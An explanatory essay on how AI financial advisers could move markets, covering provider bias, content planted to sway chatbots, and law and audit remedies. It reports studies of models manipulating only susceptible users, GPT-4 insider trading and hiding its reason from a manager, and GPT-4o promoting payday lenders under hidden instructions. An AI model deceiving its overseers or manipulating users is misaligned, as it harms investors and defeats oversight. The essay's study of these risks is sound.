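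The people in the study were members of the public, most of them financially literate, so it doesn't show that models outperform professional advisers. The gap under pressure also depends on who scores the responses. Between 16 and 26 percent of people reported dropping their warning, but an AI judge that read their messages to an enthusiastic investor found that only 4 to 12 percent had.

The models endorsed even sound investments, such as an S&P 500 index fund, only 44 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for people. This general caution makes a score of zero easier to achieve, but it can't explain the whole result, because the models clearly distinguished the sound investments from the frauds.

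A model's owner can train it and write the instructions it receives before every conversation, while a customer can only argue with it. Powdthavee's main experiment used no such instructions. In a follow-up, instructions aimed at keeping users satisfied weakened the warnings by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, although every answer still contained a warning.

The difference is clearest in GPT-4o, which endorsed none of Powdthavee's frauds, however keen the investor seemed. In Maier and colleagues' tests, hidden instructions told it to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and it promoted one to a user in financial distress in all 100 trials. Payday loans are legal in many American states, so the model may not have classed them as fraud. But a provider could also profit from market influence without fraudulent investments, by having its adviser favor one respectable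 share over another.

### What influence is worth to a provider

A reputation for moving markets lets a provider achieve the same effect with a smaller bias. Suppose a million users ask an adviser which share to buy, and it normally names a certain company in 10 percent of its answers. The provider secretly raises this to 11 percent, so 10,000 more users get the recommendation. If 36 percent of them act on it and each spends $1,000, they buy an extra $3.6 million of the company's shares.

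If the adviser is known for moving prices, and doubters add 60 cents for every dollar that trusting users spend, the provider can get the same $3.6 million by raising the rate to only about 10.6 percent. An auditor who knew the honest rate was 10 percent would need about 5,700 independent answers for an 80 percent chance of catching the larger bias, but about 14,500 for the smaller one. The example assumes that the doubters know what the adviser is telling other people, which they often won't if its advice is private.

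An AI provider whose system's recommendations move markets could sell favorable ones or charge companies to avoid hostile ones. It might not have to make a threat, because companies that suspected advertisers got more favorable answers would have a reason to advertise, whether or not they were right. There is no evidence that an AI provider has sold recommendations or threatened companies with hostile ones in this way.

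A large provider may decide against using its AI to manipulate markets, since exposure could cost it far more than it gained from one trade. An employee might judge the risk differently. xAI, which develops Grok, blamed the chatbot's "white genocide" claims on an unauthorised change to its instructions. If that account is right, one person could, without the company's approval, alter what a popular adviser told its users. A similar change favouring a small company's shares would probably attract much less notice.

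### Outsiders who shape what the adviser reads

Companies already try to influence how chatbots describe them. In August 2026 the website that published Southern's article was advertising a webinar called "How Freshpet Earned AI's Trust", about how a pet-food maker got Google's AI answers to cite it. Most of this work is ordinary marketing. But an outsider who wanted to exploit an adviser's influence over prices would buy an asset, get the adviser to describe it favorably, and then sell to the people who followed the advice.

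An outsider has less control than the provider, because an adviser draws on many sources and other people are trying to influence it too. The measured effects vary widely. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term "generative engine optimization" for such efforts, reported raising a source's visibility in AI answers by up to 40 percent in tests. Greater visibility doesn't guarantee influence, since an adviser can cite a company without recommending it, and users can ignore a recommendation.

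Studies of propaganda suggest that chatbots sometimes repeat false claims that outsiders plant online. In March 2025 the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Russian websites 33 percent of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found a rate of only 5 percent, and suggested that chatbots mostly cited such sites when they had few better sources. If so, chatbots are less likely to repeat planted claims about Apple, which thousands of journalists and analysts cover, than about small companies and new tokens, whose prices are also the easiest to move.

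Financial advice may be exposed in the same way, because the models that Carlin and colleagues studied favoured shares in the news, and those that Hu and Zhao studied tended to adopt false analyst ratings. Neither study measured whether anyone had moved a price this way.

If an adviser had a reputation for moving markets, an outsider might be able to exploit it with a fake screenshot of a "buy" recommendation, without changing the adviser's answers. Traders who expected others to react would have a reason to buy before checking whether the screenshot was real. The price might fall once the provider denied the recommendation, but the forger could have sold by then. Somebody who broke into the adviser's controls, as the thief who robbed aixbt did, could send a recommendation through the adviser itself.

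### Could a model seek influence for itself?

A model would seek influence over markets only if its training gave it some aim that moving prices would serve. It would also have to recognise that its answers affect prices, which is hard to tell from a single conversation. But copies of one model tend to answer the same question alike, so a tendency learned in training could appear in millions of conversations at once without the copies exchanging messages or planning to coordinate.

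Several kinds of training could reward such a tendency. A developer might score an AI's forecasts against prices that its users had already moved. A developer might also let an AI both advise people and trade, and reward it for its trading profits, which would give the AI the same incentives as the institution in Alzahrani's model. Rewarding an AI for users' approval could also encourage the tendency, if users were pleased whenever an asset it recommended rose within the hour.

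In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of these users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate that 2 percent while behaving properly with the others. A model that learned to do this with investors could pass a test that used only careful, sceptical ones.

A reputation for influence would increase the reward for exaggerating when a forecaster is scored on accuracy. In the earlier example of a forecast that raised a share's chance of rising, exaggerating improved the score by only 0.004. If doubters also acted on the forecast and doubled its effect, the best-scoring forecast would be 100 percent, although the share would then rise only 90 percent of the time. The gain from exaggerating would be 0.039, about nine times as large.

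No one has shown that a deployed AI system has sought influence over markets for its own ends. The closest evidence comes from a 2023 simulation by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 traded shares for an imaginary firm that was pressing it for better results. It received an insider tip, traded on it although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and usually hid the real reason from its manager. The experiment shows that a model under pressure to make money can deceive the people it works for. It does not show that a model would seek power over prices, because GPT-4 was trying to meet the firm's targets and had no audience to influence.

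## How such influence could be limited

Most existing law on market influence targets profit, because a speaker who can't gain from moving a price has little reason to mislead anyone about it. Such laws would help against a provider that traded on its chatbot's advice. But even when nobody seeks a profit, a million users can act on the same honest mistake, and an adviser's followers can make its forecasts come true by trading on them. Limiting those effects depends more on how providers design AI advisers and how people judge the advisers' records.

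### Trading on one's own advice

Scalping is when an adviser buys an asset, recommends it, and then sells it to the people who follow the recommendation. The leading U.S. decision on scalping is the Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). The firm mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, it bought a company's shares shortly before recommending them as a long-term investment. Each time, the price rose within days and the firm sold at a profit without telling its subscribers.

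The lower courts sided with the firm because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had not shown that the firm meant to harm its subscribers or that they had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that courts can make an adviser disclose such trading even if he sincerely believes in his recommendations. An adviser who trades on the effect of his own advice may, consciously or not, choose shares based on how his readers will react instead of on the shares' long-term prospects.

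The Court required the adviser to disclose its trading but not to stop it. Disclosure helps subscribers who trust the adviser, since they have good reason to ignore a recommendation from someone who plans to sell next week. It has less effect on followers like the LIBRA sceptic. She never believed the recommendation, so disclosure deters her only if she expects it to deter other buyers, and she will still buy if she thinks few people will read it.

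A ban on trading would stop speakers from profiting when their statements move a market. An AI provider could bar itself and its staff from owning the individual assets its chatbot recommends while still allowing broad funds, much as the Fed now restricts its senior officials. It could also stop the chatbot from recommending a share while the provider is trading it, like a central bank's quiet period. However, a sudden refusal to discuss the share might reveal the trade.

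A complete ban on financial ties is impossible for some providers. Google can't avoid having an interest in its own shares, and Amazon won't sell its stake in Anthropic to make Claude's answers about Amazon more credible. These providers could show a notice beside any answer about a company they have financial ties to. The app's ordinary software should add the notice, because the models that Wu and colleagues tested often failed to mention sponsorships. Nobody appears to have tested whether such notices or bans make an AI adviser's recommendations less biased.

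### A provider that owns what its chatbot recommends

Suppose a provider secretly owns $50 million of a small company's shares. Its chatbot recommends them, the price rises by 5 percent, and the provider sells for a gain of $2.5 million. Whether the provider has broken the law depends largely on what each person involved knew.

Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, forbids false statements, misleading omissions and fraudulent schemes in connection with buying or selling securities. If managers told the model to promote the shares and deny that the provider owned any, the rule would very probably apply. But the SEC has to show that the accused meant to deceive or, in most courts, was at least reckless. If instead the finance department bought the shares without telling the engineers, and the model recommended them because the company was in the news, the provider would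 gain the same $2.5 million without anyone intending to deceive.

Regulators may also be reluctant to pursue such a case. The SEC's enforcement division now clearly distinguishes error from fraud, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Setting the Tone*.

Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which the U.S. Supreme Court applied in the Capital Gains case, a court can order disclosure without the SEC proving an intent to harm. But the Act covers only investment advisers, and it excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications. The Court interpreted that exclusion broadly in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe had stolen from a bank and misappropriated a client's money, and the SEC had revoked his company's registration as an adviser. The Court still let him publish investment newsletters, because they gave every reader the same disinterested advice and he didn't time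 them to market events.

A chatbot is hard to classify as either an adviser or a publisher. If a user connects her accounts and asks what to sell, the chatbot tailors its answer to her portfolio, which the Court considered the mark of an adviser. The trial court had barred Lowe from advising subscribers individually, and he didn't challenge its ruling on the telephone hotline he had advertised. A chatbot that discusses a user's own finances is more like that hotline than the newsletters.

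Someone who asks for ten promising shares without mentioning her finances gets something closer to a newsletter. Even then, the secret $50 million holding might disqualify the provider from the exclusion, because the Court expected genuine publications to be disinterested. Three justices wanted a narrower exclusion, partly so that the SEC could act against scalping. The majority replied that other laws also covered scalping, and that the SEC had recently used Rule 10b-5 successfully against a newsletter publisher. Under that rule, though, the SEC would again face the problem of proving intent.

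European law describes the provider's trade more directly. Under Article 12(2)(d) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, it is manipulation to take a position in an asset, use access to traditional or electronic media to voice an opinion about it, and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The opinion doesn't have to be false. But a court would have to decide whether a million private chatbot answers count as an opinion voiced in the media, and whether a provider takes advantage of its access if its finance department didn't know what the chatbot was recommending.

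Article 20 requires people who produce investment recommendations to present them objectively and disclose their interests. It applies to recommendations intended for the public or for distribution channels, which can include social media posts. ESMA says that people who often make recommendations, seek a large audience and present themselves as experts may have to disclose more, BusinessNow reported. A popular chatbot makes recommendations constantly, but each answer goes to one person, and its provider usually denies offering professional advice.

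Lawmakers could remove much of this doubt by requiring any company whose AI adviser has more than, say, a million users to disclose its trades in the assets the adviser recommends, regardless of intent. Providers might object that this burdens free speech, which was a concern in Lowe's case. But disclosure is a much lighter burden than a licence, and the chatbot could still recommend any share.

### Manipulative design and the duty of loyalty

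Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. For the ban to apply, the technique must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the provider intended harm.

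A small slant in financial advice might still escape the ban. In the earlier example of a provider that secretly changed one answer in a hundred, 3,600 more people each bought $1,000 of a company's shares. If the price later fell by 5 percent, they would lose $180,000 in total, but a court might not consider each person's $50 loss a significant harm.

The ban also does little about people who buy on a recommendation they doubt. Someone who thinks the recommendation is wrong, but buys because she expects others to follow it, is making an informed decision. The chatbot hasn't deceived her, although her purchase adds to the chatbot's influence over the price.

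A duty of loyalty is broader, because it requires acting in the client's interest whatever technique the adviser uses. In May 2024, ESMA told EU investment firms that they must still act in each client's best interest when they use AI to serve small investors, according to Markets Media's *ESMA Provides Guidance on AI in Investment Services* (2024). American investment advisers have a similar duty. This leaves a gap for general-purpose chatbots, because most of their providers are not licensed to give financial advice.

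Britain is looking at the gap in how it regulates chatbots that give financial advice. *The Mills Review*, a July 2026 study for the Financial Conduct Authority, found that about 26 percent of British adults trust general-purpose chatbots for financial advice, and that few know they would have no formal route to compensation. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* pointed out that chatbots can steer consumers without the obligations that regulated firms carry, which makes competition between the two uneven.

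The review did not recommend regulating these chatbots yet. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), it called for a study of their impact within three to six months, which means by about January 2027. Existing rules for licensed firms stay the same, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for their customers. The FCA also plans to publish examples of good and poor practice, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

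The main unsettled question in the United States is when an AI model or its developer must register as an adviser. Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* reported that in February 2026 the head of the SEC's investment management division listed the registration of AI models among the questions regulators might face. In June, seven members of Congress asked the SEC when an AI developer must register (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also urged the SEC to return to the issues in its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in 2025.

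SEC Chairman Atkins sees no need for an entirely new set of rules and says firms remain responsible for the tools they use (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). SEC examiners are asking investment advisers how they train and supervise staff who use AI, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). The examiners are questioning licensed firms, not the companies that make the chatbots. The SEC also brought fewer enforcement cases in the year to September 2026, 348, though its leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

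Extending the duty of loyalty to every chatbot could do harm if providers responded by making their chatbots refuse to discuss money. Mezzi's assistant mostly improved its users' portfolios, and many people who ask a free chatbot couldn't afford a human adviser. A narrower duty could apply only when a chatbot recommends a specific investment to a specific person. It would not cover general explanations, and a provider could meet much of it by disclosing or avoiding conflicts of interest.

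### Telling fewer people, or telling them less precisely

Even an honest adviser can have too much influence if everyone hears it at once. In *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (2008), Cornand and Heinemann studied what happens in the Morris–Shin game if only a fraction *P* of people receive the public signal. The others rely on their private signals. Those who receive the public signal know that only some of the others can react to it, so they have less reason to follow it themselves:

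weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − *rP*))

This is the earlier formula with *r*, the strength of the coordination motive, multiplied by *P*. The table uses an *r* of 0.9 and the earlier example of a doubted speaker, whose signal is a tenth as precise as a private one.

| Share who hear the speaker | Weight they give the signal | Rise in the average action if the speaker secretly adds 10 | Expected loss |
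|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 5.0 | 2.75 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 0% | none | 0 | 1.00 |

Cutting the audience to 40 percent makes the lie almost 90 percent less effective, because fewer people hear it and those who do give it less weight. An audience of about this size is also best for society here, slightly better than silence. Cornand and Heinemann show more generally that it can be best to give the most precise signal available to only a fraction of people.

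One objection to limiting the audience is that it is unfair. In the example, people who hear the speaker have an expected loss of 0.93, while the others have a loss of 1.00. The gap could be much larger in real markets, because people who heard a recommendation first could buy before the others and then sell to them. American fair disclosure rules forbid listed companies from giving important information only to selected investors for much the same reason. Giving the best share tips only to paying customers would therefore be a particularly bad way for a provider to limit its audience.

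Restricted information also spreads. *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (Hüning and Meub, 2016) extends the model to two periods. Informed people act first, and the others then learn roughly what the signal was from the media or from other people's actions. The first group expects this, so it gives the signal even more weight than if the others never found out. The best initial audience is therefore considerably smaller than in Cornand and Heinemann's model. If screenshots showed everyone exactly what the chatbot had said, the table's 40 percent would become 100 percent, and the lie would again raise the average action by 5.

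Another approach is to tell everyone, but less clearly, so that people interpret the message in different ways. Baeriswyl and Cornand, in *Reducing Overreaction to Central Banks' Disclosures* (2014), showed that in theory this can reduce overreaction by exactly as much as telling fewer people can. Their laboratory experiment gave no clear reason to prefer either method. Unclear messages avoid the unfairness of telling only some people, but make the advice less useful to everyone. They could also help a dishonest speaker, as vagueness does in Van Bommel's model of rumours.

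A fairer option is for AI providers to answer everyone but not publicise what the chatbot tells them. For example, a provider could avoid publishing a daily list of the shares its chatbot recommends most, or advertising how far prices rose after its recommendations. Each user would still get the full answer, but people who doubted the advice would know less about what others had been told. However, outsiders would find it harder to notice if the chatbot's advice was biased. Giving auditors the same information, or publishing it months later, would reduce this problem.

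### Several advisers instead of one

If people consulted several advisers, the advisers' separate mistakes could partly cancel out. Suppose each adviser's estimate of a share's value has a typical error of $3, which it passes on to all its users. The table shows the typical error in the average of users' estimates. It leaves out users' own mistakes, which nearly cancel out in a large crowd.

| Advisers' shares of the market | Separate errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.7 |
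|---|---|---|
| One with 100% | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| One with 60%, four with 10% each | $1.90 | $2.72 |
| Five with 20% each | $1.34 | $2.62 |

Five equal advisers cut the typical error by more than half if their errors are uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.7, they cut it by only about an eighth, and even a thousand advisers couldn't bring it below $2.51. Chen and colleagues found correlations about this high between rival companies' models. They compared forecasts, not errors, so the results are only a rough guide, but they suggest that having more companies would help much less than it seems.

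Models from rival companies can agree because they learn from much of the same public text, and a popular article about a company may be in the training data of all of them. Developers also train models on other models' answers and reward them for the kinds of answers that people like. When the models search the web, they may find the same few pages. Foster and Sherman warned the SEC that agents with similar training data could trade alike and make market stress worse. More diverse advice would probably require advisers to use different evidence, such as separate company data or research by different analysts, which costs more than rebranding an existing model.

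A limit on any one adviser's market share would have the same weakness. In the table, breaking up the adviser with a 60 percent share reduces the typical error from $1.90 to $1.34 if errors are separate, but only from $2.72 to $2.62 if they are correlated. A limit could also force people to use a worse adviser. But it would still reduce any one company's power to move prices deliberately, since a secret instruction to one model wouldn't affect the others. Regulators could do this more gently by stopping brokers and phone makers from tying their customers to a single AI adviser.

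The SEC is unlikely to require firms to use different models. Atkins warned that errors could spread at alarming speed if many firms adopted the same tools, but he also said that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. Regulators can at least avoid making the problem worse by keeping any single system's risk scores out of their rules, so that firms are not required to rely on it as they once were on rating agencies.

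Varying one model's answers at random is cheaper than building several models, but it doesn't correct a shared mistake. In the earlier example of 10,000 investors, each person's estimate was typically wrong by $5, which combined the chatbot's shared error of $3 with a personal error of $4. If the chatbot added a random error of $4 to each answer, each person's typical error would rise to $6.40. These random errors would cancel out across the crowd, leaving the average still wrong by about $3 and the market price no more accurate.

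Randomly varying a chatbot's recommendations could weaken the motive to follow them just because others will, since users who doubt the advice would be less sure that others had received the same recommendation. Varying answers only among equally good choices would do the least harm to users. If ten cheap index funds are equally suitable, naming one at random to each user harms nobody, though it also makes little difference to prices. For individual shares, the chatbot would have to know which ones are equally good, and there is little evidence that it does.

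### Scoring forecasts later

An adviser's followers can push a price towards its forecast, so its record should be based on prices after their influence has faded. In the earlier example, followers raised a share worth 100 to 108 after a forecast of 120. If their effect kept halving every ten trading days, about as fast as the initial fall that van der Beck and colleagues measured for funds, the price would be about 101 after thirty trading days. The forecast's error would then be 19 instead of 12, close to the 20 it would have been without the followers' influence.

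Judging forecasts by later prices makes skill harder to measure, because other news also moves the price. Typically, a share that moves by 2 percent in a day moves by about 11 percent over thirty days. An auditor would need roughly thirty times as many forecasts to measure the adviser's accuracy as precisely with thirty-day prices as with one-day prices. A new adviser might therefore go years without a reliable record, and its provider would have a strong incentive to advertise the one-day results instead.

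Scoring forecasts on several dates would partly solve this. A provider could publish results after one day, thirty days and a year, and commit to those dates before making the forecasts so that it couldn't choose the most flattering date. A large gap between the one-day and one-year results would be a warning sign. Later scoring doesn't help when a forecast of default helps cause the default, so the provider should also publish its record on sales forecasts.

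When developers train a model, they should reward it for forecasting events that its users can't influence. But the model would then learn less about prices, which many customers want to know about.

### Leaving thinly traded assets alone

Because thinly traded assets are the easiest to move, a provider could limit how far it lets its users move any asset's price, such as to 1 percent. By the square-root formula that van der Beck and colleagues use, users' orders for shares in a large company with a daily volatility of 2 percent could reach 25 percent of a day's trading before they passed the limit. For a token with a daily volatility of 20 percent, orders could reach only 0.25 percent of a day's trading.

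If $1 million of the token changed hands each day, the limit would be $2,500, so three users spending $1,000 each would exceed it. A popular chatbot couldn't recommend such a token without breaking the rule. It could recommend a company with $1 billion of shares traded each day until orders from the chatbot's users approached $250 million.

Criminals already prefer markets like the token's. ESMA describes "ramp-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters advertise fake investment groups on social media, move victims to private chats, and get them to push up the price of rarely traded shares, which the fraudsters then sell. US complaints about this kind of fraud rose by 300 percent in 2025. A chatbot known never to give price targets for such assets would also be harder to impersonate, because traders would have good reason to think a screenshot of it giving one was fake.

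Refusing to help could send users to someone worse, such as an influencer who owns the token. It could also deprive small, honest companies of attention that helps them raise money. A chatbot can avoid much of this harm by explaining a company's accounts, describing the risks and pointing out who profits if the price rises, without giving a price target or telling people to buy. Some users would still treat a favourable explanation as a recommendation, so the provider would have to watch how much they traded afterwards.

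### Comparing advice with holdings

A provider can profit from a bias too small for users to notice, so someone has to compare what its chatbot recommends with what the provider owns. Alzahrani's comparison of words and trades would miss a provider that sold recommendations, so an auditor would also need to see its advertising and partnership contracts. Quarterly reports of holdings wouldn't be enough, because a provider could buy a share, have its chatbot recommend it, and sell it within a week.

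An auditor could check whether a chatbot names a company more often after its provider buys the company's shares. If the rate rose from 10 to 11 percent of answers, she would need about 11,600 answers from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, if she accepted a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. A program could collect that many in a day. But the rate might also have risen because the company was in the news, so she should compare the change with the change for similar companies whose shares the provider didn't buy.

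Test accounts could fail to reveal manipulation, because a provider could recognise them and give them honest answers, or a model might manipulate only its most susceptible users. To avoid both problems, auditors could examine a random sample of real conversations, with names and account details removed. Some users would still object to strangers reading their financial questions. Auditors could partly meet that objection by running their analysis on the provider's own computers and taking away only totals.

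A model's explanation of its advice is a poor substitute for such records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on AI systems that trade and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. In its fictional example, a false headline about an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia gets into an AI's news feed. The AI remembers that the outlook is good and buys shares days later. It would cite the upgrade as its reason, but an independent copy of the news feed would show that no such headline existed.

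Outsiders can also plant false information in what a chatbot adviser reads. Ren and colleagues describe tests of computer-generated fake financial news in which 69 percent of the fake items reached a trading system's decision and 27 percent changed the trade. Auditors would need time-stamped copies of the sources behind an answer, as well as the exact version of the model and its hidden instructions. Providers update their models often, so an auditor who repeats a question a month later may be testing a different system.

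Keeping all of this for every conversation would be expensive, and the records would attract thieves. Providers could keep full records only for answers that name a specific investment, and delete them after a few years. American banking regulators have not filled the gap. Their new guidance on how banks should check their models, issued in April 2026, excludes generative AI, as Ren and colleagues point out.

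### Using outages to track influence

Outages can help auditors learn whether anyone acts on a chatbot's answers, which they may not discover by examining the answers alone. The existing studies measured how losing ChatGPT affected the market as a whole, but regulators could follow individual assets and providers over time. If trading in a small company's shares fell by 2 percent during one chatbot's outages in 2026 and by 20 percent during its outages in 2028, investors would have come to depend on that chatbot much more.

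Outages provide limited evidence of whether an AI system's recommendations move share prices, because they are rare and brief. Providers could produce better evidence by randomly choosing 100 of 200 small companies each week and declining to give recommendations about them. If the other 100 companies' share prices then moved further, or reversed more often, the recommendations would be the likely cause. Users would temporarily lose some advice, and the provider would have to keep the list secret so that traders couldn't exploit it.

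Neither method detects manipulation, since good advice also changes what people buy, but regulators could use the results to decide where to look first. A chatbot whose silence cuts trading in a share by a fifth needs more scrutiny than one whose silence barely affects the share's price. Auditors could spend most of their time comparing the more influential chatbot's advice with its provider's trades.
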